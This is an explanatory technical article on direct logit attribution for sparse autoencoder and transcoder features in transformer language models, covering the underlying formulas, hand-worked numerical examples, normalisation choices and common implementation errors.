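# Direct logit attribution for sparse autoencoder features in transformer language models

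## What direct logit attribution measures and the model parts it uses

Direct logit attribution measures how much one part of a language model raises or lowers the score of each possible next word. It is a method from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a trained neural network does from its weights and internal activity. The part can be a layer, an attention head, a neuron or a feature, which is one of the many units into which a second network, a sparse autoencoder, splits the model's activity. For a feature, the calculation takes a few matrix multiplications and gives one number for every entry in the model's vocabulary. The method is called direct because it counts only the feature's direct effect on the output. Its main restriction is that it leaves out whatever later layers compute from the feature.

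### From tokens to logits

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its largest version, which nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020) uses as its example, first replaces each input token with a vector of 1,600 numbers using an embedding matrix. Then 48 blocks modify that vector in turn, and after the last block the model converts it into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary.

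The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on the fact that every layer adds its output to the stream, which does no processing of its own. Each block adds to the stream twice, once from its attention layer and once from its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head carries information from one token position to another. The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of input weights, then applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The results are the neuron activations, which the layer multiplies by a matrix of output weights to get the vector it adds to the stream.

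The final normalisation follows the last block and keeps the vector at a standard size. The classic form, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's components from each component, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each component by a learned gain and adds a learned bias (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Llama 2 and other recent models instead use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

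The unembedding, a matrix W_U with one column per vocabulary token, then turns the normalised vector into logits. A token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the token's column, so it is large when the two point the same way. Softmax converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so any list of effects on logits needs a baseline.

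### Features in place of neurons

Most neurons have no single meaning, which makes them poor units for this analysis even though the model computes with them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The tokens that such a neuron promotes would be a mix of unrelated ones. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few of those properties are present at once.

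Bricken and colleagues tried and failed to train models whose neurons each have a single meaning, and they use a small calculation to explain why. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and sees four equally common kinds of context, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model gets that token right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two unrelated meanings, even though this toy model has no superposition.

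A sparse autoencoder leaves the language model as it is and re-expresses its activations in other units. It writes an activation vector x as

x = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i + error

where b is a constant vector, d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is that feature's activation, and the error is whatever the reconstruction misses. The activations come from an encoder, which subtracts a bias from x, multiplies by a matrix, adds another bias and applies ReLU, so that f_i(x) is never negative. The directions are the vectors of a second matrix, the decoder. Training makes the squared error small, while a penalty on the activations keeps most of them at zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely.

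One feature in that dictionary fires on Arabic script. Its direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part, so someone who studied the model neuron by neuron would have missed the feature. This is a favourable example, because the paper's features were chosen for being easy to analyse.

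The autoencoder's training objective doesn't include the model's output, so the autoencoder could in principle learn regularities in the text that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues therefore treat a feature's effect on the logits as separate evidence that the feature plays a part in the model's computation. Direct logit attribution is their first test of this effect.

### One logit as a sum of terms

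The method rests on the additivity of the residual stream. At the last block's output,

final stream = token embedding + Σ over blocks (attention output + MLP output)

and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. Ferrando and colleagues, who leave the normalisation out of their derivation, arrive at a logit that is a sum of dot products, one for each component's output with the token's column of W_U. Each dot product is the direct logit attribution of its component.

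An MLP layer's term can be divided further because the layer's output is a sum over neurons. Each neuron adds its activation times its own vector of output weights, so its term is its activation times the dot product of that vector with the token's column. Substituting the autoencoder's equation for the neuron activations splits the MLP term into one term per feature, one for the constant b and one for the error. The error term is easy to forget, but without it the other terms do not add up to the layer's contribution.

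LayerNorm complicates splitting the logits into a sum because its divisor depends on the whole residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that the rest of LayerNorm is a fixed linear map plus a constant, so the split stays exact if the divisor is held at its actual value. Some models also apply a non-linear function to the logits after the unembedding. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, left two Gemma-4 models out of one comparison because they use such a function, a softcap.

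Even when the components' contributions sum exactly to the logit, they do not measure how the logit would change if a component were removed, because later components take the residual stream as input. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits as W_U(a + R(a)), where a is the output of one attention head and R is the computation after it. W_U a is the direct effect and W_U R(a) is the indirect effect. Suppose a head adds 2 to a token's logit directly, and a later MLP layer adds 3 only because of the head's output. Direct logit attribution assigns 2 to the head and 3 to the MLP layer, but removing the head would lower the logit by 5.

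### Logit weight and logit contribution

Researchers use the one name for two quantities, and the difference matters in practice.

A logit weight is a property of the feature. It is the change in a token's logit per unit of feature activation along the direct path. Computing it takes the decoder and the model's weights but no text, and a feature has one such weight for every token in the vocabulary. A logit contribution is a property of the feature at one position in one text:

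logit contribution = activation × logit weight ÷ normalisation scale

where the scale is the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream at that position. With a logit weight of 0.4 for some token, an activation of 5 and a scale of 2, the feature adds 1.0 to the token's logit. That multiplies the token's odds against any token whose logit stays put by about 2.7. At an activation of 0.5 the same feature adds 0.1, and when it is off it adds nothing.

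The Arabic-script feature has its largest logit weights on Arabic characters and on the byte fragments that encode them. Those weights are the same whether the model is processing Farsi or English. The feature's contribution to a logit is its logit weight multiplied by its activation, so it contributes zero to every logit on an English sentence where it is inactive. Logit weights are therefore useful for describing what a feature does in general, while contributions are needed to explain why the model predicted a particular word at a particular place. Ferrando and colleagues define direct logit attribution as the contribution, while Bricken and colleagues compute the weight without the activation and call it the logit weight.

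Confusing a feature's logit weights with its effect on the output leads to overestimates of that effect. One way logit weights could mislead, according to Bricken and colleagues, is by being so small that the feature never activates strongly enough to affect the output appreciably. A ranking of tokens by logit weight would look just as convincing in that case.

The size of a feature's logit weights also depends on how its direction is scaled. Doubling the direction and halving the activation doubles every logit weight for that feature, but leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction and the feature's contributions to the logits unchanged. Bricken and colleagues remove this ambiguity within their dictionary by fixing each direction at unit length. Comparing raw logit weights between autoencoders with different scaling conventions can mislead.

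Both quantities describe the output side of a feature. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) define a feature as a pair of vectors, an encoder column that determines when the feature activates and a decoder row that is added to the residual stream when it does. They note that either vector may be interpretable without the other. Logit weights use only the decoder row, so they don't show which texts activate the feature. They therefore complement the more common practice of describing a feature by the passages that activate it most strongly.

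### From the logit lens to autoencoder features

The method descends from the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 post on GPT-2. The lens decodes the residual stream from the middle of the network as though it were the final one. The guesses were often sensible long before the last block. After "GPT-3, an", for instance, the top guesses at intermediate layers were words like "enormous" or "massive". nostalgebraist also warned that the lens shows only part of what the activations contain.

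Later work tried to correct how the logit lens decodes intermediate vectors. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens and other fitted lenses transform the intermediate vector before decoding it, using a map estimated from a body of text, so their results can depend on that text. He et al. fitted two lenses of the same type to Ministral-3-8B, one on English text and one on Chinese. At one layer, the two lenses disagreed about the top token on every prompt, while lenses refitted on the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts. Direct logit attribution has no fitted map, though the autoencoder still depends on its training text, and its limitation is that it ignores the later layers altogether.

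Elhage and colleagues argued that, because the residual stream is only a sum, it makes more sense to study how each term connects to the logits than to study the stream as a whole. They used path expansion, writing the model as a product of layers and multiplying it out into a sum where each term is one path from input to output. The shortest path runs from the embedding straight to the unembedding. Multiplying an MLP layer's output weights by the unembedding gives each neuron's effect on each logit. They called this "a simple linear function" and added that it always holds for the last MLP layer of a network. They could do little with it because they had found few neurons with a clear meaning.

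Sparse autoencoders supplied better units, and Bricken and colleagues applied path expansion to them. With vectors written as rows, their formula for the logit weights of feature i is

d_i W_down π L W_unembed

The vector d_i is the feature's direction in the space of neuron activations, and W_down is the matrix of MLP output weights that maps it into the residual stream. The centring projection π removes the mean, and the diagonal matrix L approximates layer normalisation's scaling. W_unembed is the unembedding matrix W_U.

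Bricken and colleagues used a model with a single block, made up of one attention layer followed by one MLP layer. Only the normalisation lies between the MLP and the output, so no later layer can amplify, cancel or transform what a feature adds. A feature's direct effect on the logits is therefore its whole effect, apart from its influence on the normalisation's divisor. This lets them make a strong case that a larger activation has a larger effect on the logits. They concede that for deeper models the same claim rests on conjecture and heuristic argument. They also grant that a method that looks for linear features may work unusually well on a model whose output is so nearly linear in its features.

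Liu and Deng apply the projection at every depth of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. Their autoencoders decompose the residual stream, so the calculation applies the final normalisation and the unembedding directly to the decoder row, without W_down. For a feature in an early layer, this skips dozens of attention and MLP layers whose outputs the feature can affect.

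## Projecting a feature direction onto the vocabulary

Computing a feature's logit weights takes two steps. The first finds the vector that the feature adds to the residual stream per unit of activation, and the second multiplies that vector by the unembedding. Only the first step varies, depending on which of the model's vectors the autoencoder decomposes. This is why Liu and Deng's formula has one fewer matrix than that of Bricken and colleagues. The final normalisation comes between the two steps, but it is easier to add once they are in place.

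### From neuron activations to logits

Let a be the row vector of neuron activations in an MLP layer, with d_mlp entries. The layer adds a W_out + b_out to the residual stream, where b_out is a bias and W_out is the matrix of output weights that Bricken and colleagues call W_down. W_out has one row per neuron and one column for each of the stream's d_model entries. In an autoencoder trained on a, feature i supplies f_i d_i of that vector, so its share of what the layer adds is f_i d_i W_out. Multiplying by W_U turns this share into logits, and dividing by f_i leaves the change per unit of activation:

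logit weights of feature i = d_i W_out W_U

The shapes are 1 × d_mlp, d_mlp × d_model and d_model × d_vocab, so the result is a row with one number per vocabulary token.

A model with three neurons, a stream of four numbers and a vocabulary of four tokens is small enough to work through by hand. Its feature has the direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the rows of W_out are

- neuron 1: (5, 0, 0, 0)
- neuron 2: (0, 1.25, 0, 0)
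- neuron 3: (0, 0, 1, 1)

The feature therefore writes

u = d W_out = 0.6 × (5, 0, 0, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1.25, 0, 0) = (3, 1, 0, 0)

to the stream for each unit of activation. The direction gives more weight to the second neuron than to the first, yet u points mostly along the first coordinate, because the first neuron's output weight is four times as large. A feature's coefficients on the neurons are a poor guide to its effect on the output for this reason.

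The unembedding columns of the four tokens are A = (4, 0, 1, 1), B = (1, 1, 0, 0), C = (1, 0, 1, 0) and D = (0, 1, 1, 0). The dot products with u are

- A: 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 12
- B: 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4
- C: 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3
- D: 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

These are the feature's logit weights before any normalisation.

Leaving out W_out makes the multiplication fail here, because d has three entries and W_U has four rows. Applying W_out twice also fails, because u has four entries and W_out has three rows. The sizes differ in most real models too. In the largest GPT-2, the stream has 1,600 entries and each MLP layer has 6,400 neurons, so either mistake stops the program with an error.

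### Other places for the autoencoder

Some autoencoders decompose the MLP layer's output, after W_out, and others decompose the residual stream itself. In both cases the direction d already has d_model entries, so the product is d W_U. An autoencoder can also decompose the normalised input to an MLP layer. That input is a copy that the layer never adds to the stream, so the autoencoder's features have no direct path to the logits and no logit weights in this sense.

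A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a sparse sum of decoder vectors (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). These vectors have d_model entries, like the layer's output, so the product is again d W_U. It should not include W_out, because the transcoder replaces the whole MLP layer, including its output weights.

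A transcoder's encoder vectors also have d_model entries, so multiplying them by the unembedding matrix by mistake raises no error. They should be multiplied by the embedding matrix instead, as Dunefsky and colleagues do to find which input tokens would directly activate a feature. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are all endings of European surnames. Multiplying the same vector by the unembedding matrix would also give a ranked list of tokens, but the list would not describe the feature's output.

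Cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Circuit Tracing*, need one more step. A feature in such a transcoder reads the stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. It has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. All of these vectors end up in the same stream, so the direct path uses their sum:

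logit weights = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_k) W_U

Suppose a cross-layer feature writes (1, 1, 0, 0) at one layer and (2, 0, 0, 0) at the next. The sum is u from the example above, with logit weights 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first vector alone gives 4, 2, 1 and 1, which understates A's weight by two thirds and makes C and D equal. In the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues study, the earliest features can write to 17 layers, so a program that uses only one decoder vector could miss most of the effect.

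Mistakes are easiest to overlook in attention layers. Each head computes a short vector, a weighted average of information from other positions, and an output matrix W_O maps the heads' vectors into the residual stream. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) join the short vectors of all heads end to end and train the autoencoder on the result, so the product becomes d W_O W_U. One feature they show fires when "board" is due to be repeated, and its top token is "board". Another responds to an earlier "16", as in the phrase "aged 16 to", and its top token is "17".

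In the models Kissane and colleagues use, the vector of joined head outputs has d_model entries, so W_O is square and omitting it or applying it twice causes no shape error. The name "Attention Output SAEs" makes these mistakes more likely, because these autoencoders decompose vectors from before W_O. Other autoencoders decompose the layer's output after W_O, so projecting their features onto the vocabulary takes only d W_U.

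In the running example, let the joined vector have four entries, let d be (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), and let the first two rows of W_O match those of W_out. The correct logit weights are still 12, 4, 3 and 1. Omitting W_O gives 2.4, 1.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which swaps the order of C and D. Applying W_O twice gives 60, 16.25, 15 and 1.25, which preserves the order only because this W_O mostly stretches the coordinates. A trained W_O also mixes them, so the top tokens could be entirely different.

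The joined vector keeps each head's entries together, so d W_O is a sum with one term per head, and every logit weight splits in the same way. Kissane and colleagues estimate each head's share of a feature from the length of that head's slice of d. This measure does not depend on W_O or the token, so a head with a large share of the length can still contribute little to a given token's logit weight.

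| What the autoencoder or transcoder reconstructs | Shape of the direction | Logit weights before normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| MLP activations | 1 × d_mlp | d W_out W_U |
| MLP output | 1 × d_model | d W_U |
| Residual stream | 1 × d_model | d W_U |
| Joined attention-head outputs | 1 × (heads × head size) | d W_O W_U |
| MLP output from MLP input (transcoder) | 1 × d_model | d W_U |
| MLP outputs of several layers (cross-layer transcoder) | k vectors of 1 × d_model | (d_1 + … + d_k) W_U |

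Vectors are rows in these formulas. Kissane and colleagues use column vectors and write the attention product as W_U W_O d, which is the same calculation with every matrix transposed.

### Checking that the terms add up to the logit

Each feature's contribution is one term in an exact sum. Write N for the final normalisation with its divisor frozen at the value it takes on the actual input, and without its learned bias. N is then a linear map, so it acts on each part of the stream separately. For an autoencoder on MLP activations, the logit of token t, with unembedding column w_t, is

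logit of t = Σ_i f_i N(d_i W_out) · w_t (the features)
+ N(b W_out) · w_t (the decoder bias)
+ N(error × W_out) · w_t (the reconstruction error)
+ N(b_out) · w_t (the MLP layer's own bias)
+ N(rest) · w_t (the embeddings and all other layers)
+ c_t

The constant c_t collects the normalisation's learned bias, multiplied by w_t, and the bias that some models add after the unembedding.

The terms in the sum depend on where the autoencoder is applied. If it reconstructs the MLP output, that vector already includes b_out, so adding b_out separately counts it twice. With a residual-stream autoencoder, the features, decoder bias and reconstruction error account for everything up to that layer, so the remaining terms come only from later layers. Features from two residual-stream autoencoders at different depths can't go into one sum, because both describe much of the same stream.

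Here is the sum for the running example at one token position, still without normalisation. The feature has an activation of 2, and no other feature is active. The neuron activations are (1.4, 1.6, 0.5), made up of (1.2, 1.6, 0) from the feature, (0.2, 0, 0.2) from the decoder bias and (0, 0, 0.3) from the error. The MLP layer has no bias of its own, and the embeddings and attention layer together add (−4, 1, −1.5, −1.5).

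| Term | Vector in the stream | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | (6, 2, 0, 0) | 24 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Decoder bias | (1, 0, 0.2, 0.2) | 4.4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Error | (0, 0, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Other components | (−4, 1, −1.5, −1.5) | −19 | −3 | −5.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | (3, 3, −1, −1) | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The last row shows the logits the model computes from the full residual stream. The feature contributes 4 more to C's logit than to D's, but the two tokens end up with equal logits because the other components lower C's.

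This comparison should be the first test of any implementation. It needs one ordinary run of the model and catches most of the errors described above, including the silent ones with W_O, since a sum that leaves out W_O doesn't reproduce the logits. It should cover the whole vocabulary at several positions. In the example, a program that omitted the error term would get B exactly right but be off by 0.6 on A.

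The pattern of a mismatch helps locate its cause. A mismatch that differs between tokens but stays the same at every position points to c_t. One that varies between positions only inversely with the normalisation scale points to a bias inside a layer, such as b_out.

The logit_attrs function in the TransformerLens library does the last part of this calculation. According to the source code in *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), it takes a stack of vectors from the residual stream, normalises them with the stored scale, and multiplies them by the unembedding column of the chosen token. It doesn't add the unembedding bias, so the user has to add it before comparing the total with the model's logit. If the stack contains individual attention heads, the user also has to include the attention layers' biases, because each layer's output is the sum of its heads plus a bias.

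Checking that the terms sum to the right total is a weaker test when one of them is defined by subtraction. TransformerLens can add a "remainder" to a stack of heads or neurons, equal to the full residual stream minus the stack's sum. With that remainder included, the total is right even if the user has left out half the heads. Likewise, if a program matches feature activations with the wrong directions, the autoencoder's error term absorbs the difference and the total is still right. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the decomposition is correct unless the error is also about as small as the autoencoder's published reconstruction quality implies.

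The test can't detect wrong labels either, and an example in the library's documentation has one. The example computes attributions for the token "road" after "Why did the chicken cross the", for ten components at seven positions. It then finds the index of the largest of the 70 values and uses that index to look up a name in the list of ten components. It prints the name of the fourth attention layer, which is sixth in the list, but the sixth of the 70 values belongs to the token embedding at the sixth position. The printed label is therefore wrong even if all 70 attributions are correct.

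### How large the error term is

In practice the error is too large to ignore. For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% with their largest cross-layer transcoder, which has 10 million features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model from Anthropic, the error is 21.7% with 30 million features. Kissane and colleagues instead measure how much the model's predictions worsen when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces an attention layer's joined head outputs. Across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, using the reconstruction avoids between 76% and 99% of the damage caused by replacing those outputs with zeros. Neither measure gives the error's share of a particular logit, which can be higher or lower.

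Decomposing the whole model leaves an error term from every layer. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) train autoencoders on GPT-2's word embedding and attention outputs, and use transcoders for the MLP layers. They write the residual stream as the sum of all these features, one error term per module, and the positional embedding. They also prove a version of the identity for graphs that follow indirect paths. The attributions of all the starting nodes add up to the value of the output node, even after pruning, so the researchers can measure how much of a logit a small graph accounts for without rerunning the model.

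Ge and colleagues remove the error nodes before looking for a circuit because they consider them uninterpretable. Ameisen and colleagues keep them as separate nodes, and their corrected model reproduces the original logits exactly on the prompt they study. Keeping the errors seems the better default for attribution, since it shows how much of a prediction the features leave unexplained. But the exact match is weak evidence about mechanism because, as Ameisen and colleagues note, two models can have identical activations on one prompt and still compute them differently.

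### Why logit weights from different dictionaries have different sizes

The scale of a dictionary's directions can greatly affect logit weights but does not affect contributions. In the running example, d has length 1 and the feature's activation is 2. If the dictionary stored the direction as (6, 8, 0), the feature's activation on the same text would be 0.2. The logit weight for A would be 120 instead of 12, but the contribution would still be 24.

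Training methods set this factor in different ways. Kissane and colleagues, like Bricken and colleagues, use directions of unit length. Some such rule is needed when the sparsity penalty depends only on the activations, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match. Ameisen and colleagues instead penalise the activation multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder vectors. Rescaling doesn't change that product, so the penalty doesn't favour one length over another, and the raw logit weights of two features in the same dictionary may be on different scales.

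Features with unit-length directions can still write vectors of different lengths to the residual stream. The vector u has length √10, about 3.2, although d has length 1, and a feature that used only the third neuron would write a vector of length √2. W_out causes this difference, which is a real property of the model and should stay in the logit weights. Multiplying each logit weight by the feature's typical or largest activation on ordinary text allows a comparison that holds under any convention. The result is a contribution before division by the normalisation scale.

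The scaling of the model's activations is a second source of confusion. Some training programs divide every activation vector by a constant so that the same settings work across layers and models. Suppose the constant is 4. The autoencoder then receives vectors a quarter of their true size and, with a direction of unit length, gives the running example's feature an activation of 0.5. Multiplying this by the logit weight of 12 gives a contribution of 6 to A, but the true contribution is 24. Multiplying either the activation or the direction by 4, but not both, corrects the error. Scaling the activation leaves the logit weight at 12, while scaling the direction raises it to 48, and either way the contribution is 24.

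The sum test catches a missing constant if the program computes the error in the scaled units. If the program instead subtracts the scaled reconstruction from the unscaled activations, the total is still correct, so the test passes even though the error term is far too large.

### Projecting a whole dictionary

All features can be projected at once by stacking their directions into a matrix, one row per feature, and multiplying it by the same matrices. Most of Kissane and colleagues' autoencoders for GPT-2 Small have 24,576 features. The model's residual stream has 768 entries and its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the product with W_O takes about 14 billion multiplications and the product with W_U about 950 billion. A modern GPU does this in seconds at most. The result has 1.2 billion logit weights, which take up about 5 gigabytes at four bytes each.

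The order of multiplication affects how much computation is needed. For an autoencoder on GPT-2 Small's MLP activations, which have 3,072 entries, mapping the directions into the stream first takes about a quarter of the computation needed to multiply W_out by W_U and apply the result to every feature. If only one token matters, it takes even less computation to multiply W_out by that token's unembedding column once and take the dot product of the result with each direction. TransformerLens offers the same shortcut for neurons. According to its documentation, storing every neuron's full vector in the stream takes so much memory that it works only for small models or short inputs.

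With larger dictionaries, storage becomes the main difficulty. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations to train, or about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. The model's residual stream has 2,304 entries and its vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so projecting all the features takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, or roughly five seconds at the same speed. The output would be about 500 billion numbers, or about a terabyte at two bytes each. It makes sense to process the features in batches and keep only the highest and lowest tokens for each, plus a few summary statistics.

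Extremely rare or unused tokens are best left out of lists of a feature's top tokens. Bricken and colleagues exclude them, and suggest that they may resemble the "anomalous tokens" found by other researchers, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". If a token is hardly ever the correct next token in training, the model has little opportunity to learn a useful unembedding column for it. A feature can have a large dot product with that column by accident, which would rank the token above the ones the feature helps to predict.

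Dropping tokens does not change the remaining logit weights before a zero point is chosen, and the sum test still holds for each token separately. However, it changes the top of every ranking and any average or median over the vocabulary, so a published list of top tokens should state the frequency cut-off used.

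## Accounting for the final layer normalisation

The logit weights of 12, 4, 3 and 1 in the running example are calculated as if the residual stream went straight into the unembedding. In most language models, it first passes through LayerNorm or RMSNorm. Every operation in this normalisation except the division can be split exactly between features, and researchers treat the divisor in several ways.

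### Taking LayerNorm apart

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write LayerNorm for a stream vector x with n entries as

LN(x) = ((x − μ) / σ) ⊙ γ + β, where σ = √((1/n) Σ_h (x_h − μ)² + ε)

Here μ is the mean of the entries, σ their standard deviation, γ the learned gain and β the learned bias, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The constant ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero, so the calculations below omit it.

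Subtracting the mean is the centring projection π. As a matrix, π is the identity minus a matrix whose entries all equal 1/n. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so a program can centre each feature's vector separately and still get the right total. In the running example u = (3, 1, 0, 0) has a mean of 1, so πu = (2, 0, −1, −1), and the logit weights become

- A: 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 6
- B: 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2
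- C: 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1
- D: 0 × 1 − 1 × 1 = −1

Centring lowers each token's weight by the sum of the token's unembedding column times the mean of u. That sum is 6 for A and 2 for the other tokens, so A's lead over B falls from 8 to 4. D's weight also changes sign. A program that leaves out π on a LayerNorm model therefore gets the differences between tokens wrong, and softmax depends on those differences. Subtracting a mean over the vocabulary, by contrast, leaves these differences unchanged.

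The gain γ can be folded into the unembedding, because multiplying each entry of the stream by its gain and then applying W_U gives the same result as first multiplying each row of W_U by the corresponding gain. The TransformerLens library does this with its fold_ln option. The gain can change which token ranks first. If the first entry of γ were 0.25 and the rest were 1, the example's logit weights would be 0, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, and B would rank above A. Applying the gain to a matrix that already includes it squares the gain without causing an error message.

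A program can also fold π into the unembedding by subtracting each column's mean from its entries. It has to multiply the columns by the gain before centring them, because LayerNorm centres the stream before it applies the gain.

The learned bias adds β W_U to the logits. This term does not come from any feature and is already included in the constant c_t in the full sum for a token's logit. The mean, gain and bias are now accounted for, leaving only the division by σ, which is non-linear.

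RMSNorm has fewer parts:

RMSNorm(x) = (x / √((1/n) Σ_h x_h² + ε)) ⊙ γ

RMSNorm subtracts no mean and has no learned bias, so it only divides and applies the gain. If the example's model used RMSNorm, the feature's logit weights would stay at 12, 4, 3 and 1. Applying the mean-subtracting projection π would wrongly give 6, 2, 1 and −1. The shapes would still match, so only a comparison with the model's real logits would reveal the mistake.

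### The example with LayerNorm

Suppose the feature has an activation of 1.5 at another position in the text, and adding the other components again gives a full stream of (3, 3, −1, −1). The gain is 1 for every entry and the bias is zero. Subtracting the stream's mean of 1 gives (2, 2, −2, −2), and dividing by its standard deviation of 2 gives (1, 1, −1, −1). The four tokens' logits are then 2, 2, 0 and 0.

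The feature's contributions are its logit weights times 1.5, divided by 2:

- A: 4.5
- B: 1.5
- C: 0.75
- D: −0.75

A's logit is only 2, so the rest of the model contributes −2.5 to it. Without LayerNorm, A would lead B by 4. LayerNorm makes them equal because centring removes more from A than from B.

### Choosing the divisor

Logit weights refer to no particular text, so whoever computes them has to choose a divisor or do without one. For the running example the usual choices give these effects per unit of activation:

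| Treatment of the scale | Divisor | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Frozen at this position's value | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average over many texts (here assumed to be 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Standard deviation of the feature's own vector | 1.22 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Each row is a multiple of the others, so for a single feature the choice doesn't change the ranking of tokens or the relative sizes of their weights. It matters for comparisons between features, positions or models.

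A frozen scale gives attributions in units of the model's own logits, so it is the right choice for explaining a particular prediction. It requires running the model on each text, and its value differs at each position. Two features at the same position share the same scale, so it does not affect which of them contributes more.

An average scale gives one set of weights for all texts, in approximately the right units. The diagonal matrix L in the formula of Bricken and colleagues does this by replacing the scaling with fixed numbers. An average is inaccurate wherever the scale is unusual. Baroni and colleagues observed that the first token and end-of-text tokens consistently have a higher variance in GPT-2 models, so they excluded both when computing a target value for the scale. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at an early attention layer.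 An average for general use should also exclude these positions.

Omitting the scale is harmless when a calculation needs only the shape of the weights. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) computes a feature's logit weights as its direction times W_U, with no normalisation. Two of the statistics it derives from them, an entropy and the share of the total held by the top k tokens, begin by dividing every weight by the sum of the absolute weights, which cancels any missing divisor. The divisor does not cancel in the paper's two measures of size, the length of the weight vector and its largest absolute entry. A missing gain would distort all four statistics because it changes the shape of the weights. One of the paper's models, Gemma-2-2B, also applies a softcap to its logits, so the paper treats the weights as descriptions of shape before the softcap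 and does not compare their absolute size across model families.

### Normalising the feature's own vector

Liu and Deng apply the model's final normalisation to the decoder row itself, as though the feature were the entire residual stream. For an RMSNorm model the result is

FinalNorm(d) W_U = (√n / |d|) × d diag(γ) W_U

where |d| is the length of d and diag(γ) is the gain written as a diagonal matrix. The factor in front is a positive number shared by all tokens, so the ranking of tokens is the same as without it. Doubling d doubles |d| as well, and the two changes cancel. A feature that writes 0.1u to the stream therefore gets exactly the same weights as one that writes u, although its effect per unit of activation is ten times smaller.

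How much information this method loses depends on the dictionary. If all directions in a residual-stream autoencoder have unit length, the method multiplies every feature's weights by the same constant, so comparisons between features don't change. In the smaller Gemma-2 model, whose residual stream has 2,304 entries, the constant is 48. For an autoencoder on MLP activations, the method also removes the differences in length that come from the MLP output weights, so it loses information about which features have large effects.

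Even a constant factor matters for some uses, although it does not change the order of the tokens. Liu and Deng measure how concentrated a feature's weights are by applying a softmax to the top 100 and computing the entropy. They report that, without normalisation, nearly all the entropies are close to the maximum, with a few extreme outliers. This would be expected if the raw weights are small, since a softmax over numbers close to zero is almost uniform. Multiplying the weights by a large constant spreads the entropies out, so the choice of divisor can determine whether a feature passes a fixed entropy threshold.

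In a LayerNorm model, passing the feature's vector to the model's own LayerNorm function also adds the bias β to the result. Every feature's weights then include the term β W_U, which is the same for every feature and can change the ranking of its tokens. Subtracting β after the call removes this term.

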